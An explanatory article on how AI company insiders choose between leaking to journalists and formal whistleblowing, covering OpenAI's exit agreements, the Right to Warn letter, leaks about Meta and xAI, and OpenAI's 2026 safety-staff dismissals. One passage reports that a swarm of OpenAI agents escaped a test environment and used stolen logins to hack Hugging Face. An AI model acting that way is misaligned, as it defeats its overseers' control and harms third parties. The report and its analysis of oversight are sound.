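# Leaking to journalists or formal whistleblowing: the choice for AI company insiders

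## Confidentiality agreements and the 2024 Right to Warn letter

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general AI models. The public sees these models once they are on sale, while insiders (current and former employees and contractors of these frontier AI companies) also see the test results and the arguments over whether a product was ready. Some insiders have concluded that their employer was handling a risk badly and had to decide whom to tell.

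Insiders at AI companies can raise concerns in four ways. They can report internally to a manager, a hotline, a compliance officer or the board. They can report to an authority such as a regulator or a legislature. They can make a public statement under their own name. Or they can give a reporter information on condition that the reporter does not name them, which is an anonymous briefing, commonly called a leak. Formal whistleblowing is reporting through a channel that the company or the law has set up. Some formal reports are also protected disclosures, meaning the law forbids the employer to retaliate with dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other punishment.

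The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders, has published the histories of six people in AI and big tech who spoke under their own names. It has also published the histories of sixteen anonymous disclosures through journalists, all within about a year. AIWI selected these from more than 70 cases, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how often insiders pick each route.

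What separates the routes in practice is who ends up knowing what.

| Route | Who hears the concern | Who knows the insider's name |
|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Managers, compliance staff or directors | Usually the same people, unless the channel is truly anonymous |
| Authority | Officials, and the company if they investigate | Officials, unless a lawyer files on the insider's behalf without the name |
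| Public statement | Everyone | Everyone |
| Anonymous briefing | The reporter, then everyone | The reporter, and the company if it traces the source |

The people who receive an internal report can check it against the company's records, but they may also have the most reason to suppress it. If an insider anonymously briefs a journalist instead, the story reaches the public and the company's competitors, but readers have to rely on the reporter to judge the source's position and motives.

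### What an insider risks by speaking

Most insiders have signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal the company's confidential information. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, took confidential information to include any non-public information about a company, even internal discussions. Under that reading, if managers told each other that they did not care whether their system made fair decisions, an employee could not repeat the remark outside the company, even though it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

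Saunders defines trade secrets, a narrower category than confidential information, as information about how internal systems work that another organisation could use to copy them. Trade secret law protects this information whether or not the insider has signed anything. A memo about a rushed safety test is confidential, but leaking it would seldom help a competitor build a model, whereas leaking a description of the training method might.

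It is unclear how far a court would enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) saw some chance that a lawsuit to enforce one would fail under state law. They added that the threat of a lawsuit could still keep people quiet, which is probably more important for someone deciding whether to talk.

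Current staff also risk losing their jobs. Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that no law or contract forbids. A company can therefore fire someone for a disclosure unless a whistleblower statute covers it.

Former staff have no job to lose, but they often still hold equity. AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares or share-like units that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. While the company is private, holders cannot sell on a stock exchange and can sell only when the company arranges or permits it. The company therefore keeps leverage over people who left long ago. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen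 to it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' vested equity to keep them from criticising the company. Its exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause that barred criticism for life, even if it was based on public facts. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May. According to a passage of her article quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, employees who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Acknowledging that the agreement existed was also a breach, so people who had signed could not explain their silence.

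Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024. Time put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and AIWI reports that, by his account, it made up 85% of his family's net worth. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said that under the paperwork he had 60 days before he lost the equity, and that he and his wife decided his freedom to criticise the company later was worth more. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he could say what he thought of OpenAI but could not reveal what he had learned there.

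Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some of which carried his signature. In April 2025 Todor Markov, another former OpenAI researcher, declared in a court filing that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew and how involved he was (Fortune, 2025). Markov's account calls for some caution because he gave it in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and by then worked at Anthropic, a direct competitor.

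According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May to say that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual.

Six days had passed since the first article. Altman said his staff had already been correcting the paperwork for about a month. That may be true, but the timing better fits Kokotajlo's view that OpenAI changed course only under public pressure. Former employees had given Vox the documents, and any who had signed the agreement broke it by sharing them. The leak was about as clear a success as a leak can be, although it concerned employment contracts, which any reader can assess, and involved no technical secrets.

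OpenAI's retreat left several things open. AIWI, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, says the clause covered more than 500 former employees and that only five have publicly confirmed their release. That figure does not count everyone OpenAI released, since the company sent its message to former staff generally. Saunders had a more substantial worry, pointing out that OpenAI had not clarified whether it might bar critics from ever selling their shares. Five US senators asked the company much the same question in July 2024. OpenAI answered that it would not cancel vested equity, which did not settle whether critics could sell it. Bullock and Arnold also noted that one company's promise did not stop others from putting the same terms in their contracts.

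### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's message, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Seven signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, a mix of current and former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name, and he said publicly that he had nothing in particular to warn about.

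A much larger staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026 with a different aim. Its signers, who numbered 1,324 according to Willison (2026), wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, but 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list withheld their names, according to a copy on GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026).

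The signers of 2024 argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and owe governments only weak duties to share what they know. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

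1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism through a person's vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those bodies and with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
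4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle bears most directly on leaking. Under it, employees remain free to take concerns to the public as long as their company has no adequate process for raising them anonymously. Once such a process exists, they should use it first. If it fails, they may go public without punishment, though they should still avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

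To be "adequate", the process has to be anonymous and reach the board, the regulators and an outside body with expertise, so an ordinary company hotline would not meet the standard. Saunders's example of a bad process is a phone line to a single director who can tell who is calling and keep the matter quiet.

He also illustrated the principle with an employee called Eve, who reports a concern through her company's anonymous process. The company promises to answer within 30 days but doesn't. Eve then talks to a reporter and shares as little confidential detail as possible. In his contrasting example, Eve never tries the process and instead posts a rant on Twitter that contains intellectual property.

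Both cases are easy to judge, but it would be harder if the company replied on day 29 with an explanation Eve found unconvincing. Saunders wanted companies not to retaliate against employees who go public "claiming the process has failed", which seems to let Eve decide whether it has.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected to this. In a reply to the signers that Mowshowitz also reproduced, he called the spirit of the letter sensible but thought the policy would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose on their own judgment. He warned that releasing confidential information from these companies could be dangerous even when the motive was good. He thought it would have been enough to ask that staff be free to discuss risk without revealing confidential material. He also feared for an informal bargain under which companies had let staff voice worries about AI in public as long as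 they kept company secrets.

Achiam's description is too strong for the finished scheme, because an employee with an adequate process available would have to use it first. But he had a point about the period before such a process exists. The signers plainly believed that the companies had not yet built one, so the text would have let insiders go to the public at once. Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but was unsure about the fourth. He leaned towards an older idea, that a person facing an extreme danger should break the rule and accept the consequences.

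The fourth principle could also give leakers only limited help, because a promise not to retaliate helps people whose names the company knows. An insider who briefs a reporter anonymously relies on concealment because they have no such promise or do not believe it. If companies made the commitment and kept it, fewer insiders would need to stay anonymous.

### Dangers that break no law

The signers' main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. An employee who reports that a model is dangerous, unlike one who reports fraud, may be describing something lawful.

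In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold considered a hypothetical company that finds in a routine test that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks once a user bypasses its safeguards. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model anyway, with protections that its own employees consider easy to defeat, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Unless a disaster follows, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law, though a prosecutor might find a fitting charge after one. Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for reporting the results in confidence to a government agency would have any legal remedy. California's general whistleblower statute, then the most important protection for staff of frontier AI companies, covered only reports of violations of law.

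This weakens the usual case for going to an authority before a reporter. Legal protection is one of the main benefits of a formal report, and people who reported lawful but dangerous conduct had hardly any. Lawmakers have gone further elsewhere. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, and railroad workers when they report hazardous conditions. The lack of similar protection for AI workers prompted California's SB 53 of September 2025 and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

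Insiders who wanted to use the existing law in 2024 had to find something illegal, and they found it in the contracts. In June one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people from contacting the agency about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained. The whistleblowers' lawyers set out four alleged breaches in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

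- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep confidential the very agreements that contained the violations.
- They had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it inform past and current employees of their rights.

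The complaint was formal whistleblowing, but the public still learned of it through the press. The lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July and sent a copy to Congress. The Washington Post obtained the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office and reported on it on 13 July. According to the Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the paper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities.

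### Why the signers gave so few specifics

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, was disappointed by the Right to Warn letter on the day it came out. In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* he observed that Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Newton argued that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general alarm to their own companies' products and decisions, and have little to say about what safe development would look like.

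Newton also gave the obvious reply, that the signers' agreements forbade them to say more. That is a good answer for inside facts. OpenAI had by then released most former staff from the non-disparagement clause, but they still had confidentiality obligations, and describing a failed safety test would have been the kind of disclosure the letter sought to protect. The reply is weaker against his complaint about safe development, because the signers were free to give opinions and cite public facts. On the same day, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking, published 165 pages on the path to superintelligence and its dangers, which Newton preferred to the letter.

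Five weeks later, on 12 July, the Washington Post published more specific allegations. It reported that OpenAI's safety team had sped through the tests meant to keep its GPT-4o model from causing catastrophic harm, in order to meet a May launch date. According to Grassley's summary, multiple employees told the paper that the company had "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols.

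## Anonymous briefings to reporters in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI again faced complaints in April 2025 that it was rushing its safety tests. On 11 April the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given the staff and groups who assess its models only days to do so. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 model had days. One current tester called this "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

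AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* also cites coverage reporting that testers had once found dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month test period, so a test lasting a few days could have missed them. According to the same coverage, OpenAI had also run tests on earlier versions of its models instead of the versions it released.

Eight unnamed sources are more reliable than one, who may have misunderstood something or hold a grudge. Eight people are unlikely to be wrong about whether testers had days or months, especially if some of them ran the tests. But they may have talked to each other, and their number does little to show that the shorter tests were worse, since a company can also test faster by automating the work. An outsider would need the test plans and results to judge whether quality fell.

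Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, asked OpenAI about the story a few days later. In *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Lovely (2025) reports that a spokesperson said "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced. The spokesperson gave no testing times in that reply, but pointed Lovely to a new version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, published that day.

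The new framework appeared four days after the article, but work on it must have started before the story ran, because OpenAI's former head of preparedness had helped to prepare it before leaving that role weeks earlier. A former OpenAI safety researcher pointed out that the framework also dropped a promise to test models that had received extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. AIWI lists two other consequences of the leak, neither of them a commitment to test for longer: METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, corroborated the account, and members of Congress paid more attention.

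### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots when building and training them. It listed "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child as acceptable. It also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Horwitz, whose article is available in full in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, also reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

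Other reporters had already found that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but it was unclear from their stories whether the chatbots were malfunctioning or doing what Meta permitted. The document largely settled that question. More anonymous employees could have strengthened the case that Meta permitted the flirting, but Meta could have disputed their account of the policy much more easily than its own document.

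Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages on children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the updated rules, so outsiders could not check what the rules now permitted.

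Horwitz published a second article the same day, about a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot he thought was a real woman. In it, two people who had worked on Meta's AI products described meetings in which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, scolded managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions. Meta had no comment. If true, their account would explain why the rules were so loose better than the rules themselves do. But it depends on two unnamed people's memories of those meetings, which readers cannot check.

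The day after the articles appeared, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta. Hawley (2025) named the standards by title and asked for every draft and final version, along with records showing who had decided to change them. Senator Markey quoted the rule on children when he urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots. AIWI also lists a letter to AI companies from 44 state attorneys general, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and an overhaul of Meta's policies for teenagers.

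Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that a leak changed something. Meta removed the passages because a reporter asked about them, before the public had read them. Hawley quoted the leaked text, and he could demand the document because he knew its title.

A leaked document still has weaknesses as evidence. Readers see the passages the reporter chose. In this case, Reuters did include the standards' caveat that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. It is also unclear who supplied the document. AIWI credits an anonymous Meta employee, while Horwitz wrote only that Reuters had seen it.

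Willison (2025) found it understandable but frustrating that Meta had kept the rules private, because such documents are among the best guides to how a chatbot will behave. The passages that Reuters described concerned what chatbots may say, and a competitor could not have used them to copy Meta's models.

### Requests for abuse material at xAI

On 21 September 2025 Business Insider published an investigation of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The reporter interviewed more than 30 people, twelve of whom described explicit material, including requests for child sexual abuse material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* (2025). Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* also gives twelve. AIWI's summary overstates the number who described such requests, putting it at more than 30 current and former workers.

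Twelve is still a lot of people to make an allegation of this kind, and they had come across the material in the course of their work. One said they had quit because there was so much of it. xAI had laid off about 500 workers earlier that month, which may have left some of the former staff resentful, but that is a weaker reason to doubt the current staff who gave similar accounts.

The workers could describe what they saw on their screens, but the strongest evidence in the story came from outside the company. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States, said on the record that xAI had filed none for 2024. Companies filed 67,000 reports involving generative AI that year, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported cases.

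AIWI's headline, "zero reports made to authorities", omits the year, which was 2024. In April 2026 xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, Fernández (2026), told Senator Grassley that the company had submitted more than 135,000 reports in 2025. That total does not contradict the 2024 figure, and it reveals little about the requests that the workers saw, because Fernández did not separate Grok's reports from those of the social network X, which xAI also owned.

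He was answering an inquiry based more on official data than on press reports. Grassley (2026) had written to xAI because NCMEC told him that many companies' reports lacked details the police needed. Grassley's letter did not mention the Business Insider story. By then xAI had already resubmitted reports on 28,255 users, after NCMEC complained to it directly in late 2025. NCMEC later told Grassley that every company in his inquiry had significantly improved its reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The September story may have added to the pressure, but the documented pressure for better reports came from NCMEC and the Senate.

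AIWI goes further and credits the story with triggering criminal investigations in France and Malaysia. US officials gave a different reason for acting. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, Associated Press, 2026) reports that xAI released image generation and editing to all Grok users in December 2025, and that by January people around the world were objecting to the fake sexual images that resulted. California's attorney general opened an investigation that month and on 16 January ordered xAI to stop, citing the spread of such images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A week later 35 attorneys general wrote to the company. *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (Wisconsin Department of Justice, 2026) refers to media reports from "the past weeks" that Grok had made the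 content publicly available. Because anyone could see the images, the attorneys general did not need an insider to alert them to the problem.

Insiders' warnings to the company could matter more in court, where a state may want to prove that managers knew of the danger. New Mexico sued Musk and xAI on 1 December 2026, alleging that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned them. The state's announcement gave no dates for the warnings, as Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) noted, so nobody can yet connect them to the people who spoke to Business Insider. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections after "bad actors" misused Grok's image tool.

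### How far AIWI's survey can be trusted

The three stories are among 30 anonymous cases that AIWI tracked between March 2025 and February 2026. It has published the 16 that it classed as related to AI safety. AIWI concludes that insiders now report anonymously far more often than under their own names. That may well be right, but the survey is weaker evidence for it than it looks from the numbers.

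AIWI's *Case Studies* attributes six of the sixteen cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but the published accounts include seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

| Company | AIWI's stated total | Published accounts | What they concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 7 | Safety testing, a disbanded safety team, Altman's honesty, economic research, data centres, subpoenas to critics, the tracing of leaks |
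| xAI | 5 | 6 | Abuse material, sexual images, Grok's antisemitic output, founders leaving, a Pentagon contract, monitoring of federal workers |
| Meta | None given | 2 | Chatbot rules, the Llama 4 model |
| Anthropic | None given | 1 | Its dispute with the Pentagon |

The miscount is a smaller problem than AIWI's inclusion of stories with sources who were not anonymous company insiders. Federal employees were among the sources for the story about Grok and the monitoring of government workers, and a former Pentagon official was the main source on xAI's contract. The six sources for the Anthropic story included senior officials. Several of the people who spoke about OpenAI's subpoenas were nonprofit leaders who gave their names.

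Other cases involve company insiders but no obvious safety lapse, such as the delays to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. On a strict count, anonymous company staff described a safety problem in about six cases: the testing times, the disbanded team, Meta's rules, and three of the xAI stories. Counting manipulated benchmark results as a safety problem would add the Llama 4 case, in which Meta allegedly submitted a specially tuned model for scoring.

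AIWI also chose cases that had already made the news, so its list was unlikely to include tips that reporters could not confirm or that drew no reaction once published. Insiders therefore cannot use the survey to estimate how often a briefing achieves anything. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side either.

AIWI's claims about impact need the same care. It lists a French police raid on xAI's offices first among the "documented consequences" of anonymous disclosures, because the raid came days after The Washington Post published *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* on 2 February 2026. In that story, two people said xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. This was new and useful information, but police seldom plan a raid in a few days, and governments had been pursuing xAI over Grok's images since January. AIWI shows that the raid followed the article,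 but not that the article caused it.

### An insider who became a reporter

Lovely has been on both sides of this exchange. In early 2017, his employer, the consulting firm McKinsey, assigned him to model how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, could hire 10,000 more officers. He objected on a conference call with a senior partner, who told him that the firm "does execution, not policy". Lovely (2023) recalls in *Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower* that he couldn't point to any breach of McKinsey's values because there was none.

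He considered leaking to a newspaper and decided against it. The first weeks of the Trump administration brought so many scandals that he doubted anything he had would make a difference. He also expected that if he left, his replacement would object less. So he stayed and pushed ICE toward the slowest hiring timetable he could get.

Lovely and Savage recount in *McKinsey Is Ultraprestigious. It’s Also a Blight on the World* that he published an anonymous essay about the firm in the magazine Current Affairs in 2019. He later became a source for the book *When McKinsey Comes to Town*, and in 2023 he told the story under his own name. He had hesitated for years, partly because he feared the firm would sue or smear him.

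His early doubts about impact had some basis, since by his own account several years of critical coverage had little effect on McKinsey's client list or recruitment. His case is a useful counterweight to AIWI's list, where every leak had some result. Although he signed his account, it shares a weakness with anonymous ones, because so few McKinsey staff would talk that some details rest on his memory alone.

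As a reporter, he uses unnamed sources sparingly. His April 2025 story on OpenAI's head of preparedness took its main fact from the man's LinkedIn post announcing his new role and from a spokesperson's answers. Unnamed former employees supplied only the interpretation. One said that an earlier head of the team had at one point been the only safety-focused person there "who was empowered at all". Another complained that safety procedures were so "siloed" that staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it.

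Lovely's two exclusives of May 2025 also relied on material that others could examine, judging by his summaries in *Original reporting*. One drew on a previously unreported letter in which OpenAI defended its restructuring. The other compared Anthropic's release of a model with requirements the company had promised to meet. If such promises are public, a reporter can make this kind of comparison without any insider breaking a confidentiality agreement.

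In September 2024, Lovely argued in The New York Times that AI insiders should have a protected route to Congress. He did not conclude from his own experience that the press was enough.

### Getting to know reporters early

Staff at AI companies have practical reasons to get used to talking to journalists before they have anything to leak. Some people who worry about AI justify working at these companies partly on the grounds that they could blow the whistle one day. When that day comes, they will be frightened and short of time, and contacting a reporter will be harder if they have never done it before. A few low-stakes conversations also let them find out which reporters understand the subject. If staff never talk to reporters, company spokespeople and lobbyists will supply most of what reporters hear.

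Reporters who give this advice may benefit from it, since their careers depend on scoops and a friendly employee may one day provide one. The advice may still be right, but an insider should discount it a little.

A reporter treats a conversation as on the record, and so quotable by name, unless both sides agree otherwise beforehand. The source should settle whether the article will name them, how it will describe them, and whether the reporter may quote their words or only paraphrase. A reporter can still take information given "off the record" to other people and publish what they confirm. Reporters mostly keep these agreements because their reputation depends on it.

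Many insiders fear that a reporter will misquote them. Experienced reporters dislike corrections and look for a second source, so serious errors may be rarer than people in AI assume, and many errors are in background passages that matter little to the source. But an article about a safety test can depend on a technical detail, such as which version of the model the testers had. Anonymous sources also can't easily correct a mistake in public, because doing so could reveal who they are.

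Selective leaking is harder to guard against, because everything the source says may be true. An employee who lost an argument over a launch can pass on the memo that supports them and withhold the reply. A good reporter will ask for the reply, but only if they know or suspect it exists. The eight people in the Financial Times story may have given a fair picture of OpenAI's testing, but colleagues who thought a few days were enough had less reason to contact a newspaper.

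Readers can do little to correct for this, because "a person familiar with the matter" could be someone who ran the test or someone who heard about it from a colleague. Readers would learn much more from "a current tester of o3", but the company would also have fewer people to suspect. Insiders who want to be believed without becoming easier to identify can point the reporter to independent evidence, such as a public promise the company has broken or figures held by an outside body.

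## Leak investigations, dismissals and trust inside the companies

Companies do investigate suspected leaks. On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak and tried to trace the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Its security team called three members of the safety staff into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. On 1 October the company dismissed all three.

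### The dismissals of October 2026

Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were researchers who had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its most serious safety incident. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen logins to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, six days of access to study the incident, with Korbak as the technical contact. The third person dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

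OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the company's security team found the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him. This is weak evidence either way, because a leaker would want messages to disappear, but so would many people who like privacy, and neither side can use the deleted messages to prove its case.

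All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. By their accounts, OpenAI gave them different reasons.

| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by their own account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
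| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |

OpenAI's public explanation was much vaguer. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company added in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the safety recommendations the three made after leaving.

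These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an employee who reveals no secret can still break company rules about which channels to use and who must approve a conversation. OpenAI may also be unable to describe the information publicly without releasing it. But that doesn't explain why it would not give Korbak the details, since he presumably knew them already. Wang's case fits a leak inquiry worst, because the reason she was given doesn't involve disclosure to an outsider.

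The three also deny being the source for the Astra article. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quoted OpenAI on a "pattern of misconduct" but reported no specific accusation that any of them had talked to the site. If their denial is true, someone else talked to a reporter, and three colleagues lost their jobs in the search that followed. Insiders deciding whether to leak have reason to consider the risk to colleagues as well as to themselves.

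On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman with eleven sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

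The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" who had lost their jobs for sharing information with an outside safety group. That description assumes part of what is in dispute. By the researchers' account, they disclosed nothing confidential and were doing work OpenAI had assigned them, while by OpenAI's, the information may have had little to do with any danger. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer whose earlier analysis with Arnold had found that the law offered little protection, was more cautious for this reason. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one, but that this did not make the dismissals right.

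### Two earlier disputes

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who had also spent time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK noted at the time that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

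Aschenbrenner gave his side two months later, in an account that Zvi Mowshowitz collected. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident he sent the memo to board members, and the company formally warned him for doing so. The alleged leak concerned a different document, a set of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first and that sharing such drafts was normal at the company. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it had dismissed him rather than warning him again.

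OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised with the board had led to his departure. Outsiders cannot determine whether they did without the document and the company's record of the dismissal. Both sides agree that he went to the board, which is where a careful insider is supposed to go. If his account of the warning is accurate, OpenAI punished him for using an internal channel before it accused him of leaking.

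In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior executive in charge of product policy who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. Her case involved no alleged leak. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The company also denied that her dismissal was connected to the issues she had raised.

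In all three episodes, OpenAI may have found a reason to dismiss someone because they had objected to a decision. But objecting is part of the job for safety staff, so almost any of them the company dismisses, for good reasons or bad, will have an objection on record. Comparing how often OpenAI dismisses safety staff who object strongly with how often it dismisses those who don't would give better evidence, but nobody outside the company has those figures.

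### How OpenAI searches for sources

One of the anonymous disclosures on AIWI's list was about how OpenAI traces leaks. According to a February 2026 press report, the company's security staff used a custom version of ChatGPT to match news stories with employees who had seen the information in them. If the account is right, OpenAI can now do in minutes, after every story, what investigators used to do by hand.

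A match of this kind shows only who could have talked. It may point most often to people whose work requires them to read widely, including safety researchers who investigate incidents. The tool could therefore cast suspicion on innocent people even when it works as intended. How much that matters depends on how much evidence OpenAI requires before it acts, which the company has not explained.

### The case against leaking

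Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality, even though the dismissals make OpenAI look harsh. An insider who leaks has usually promised not to, and made that promise voluntarily. Colleagues spoke freely in front of them because of it. Breaking the promise can be right when there is a serious danger, but not just because the public would find the information interesting. Even when leaking is right, the leaker still owes something to the people who trusted them.

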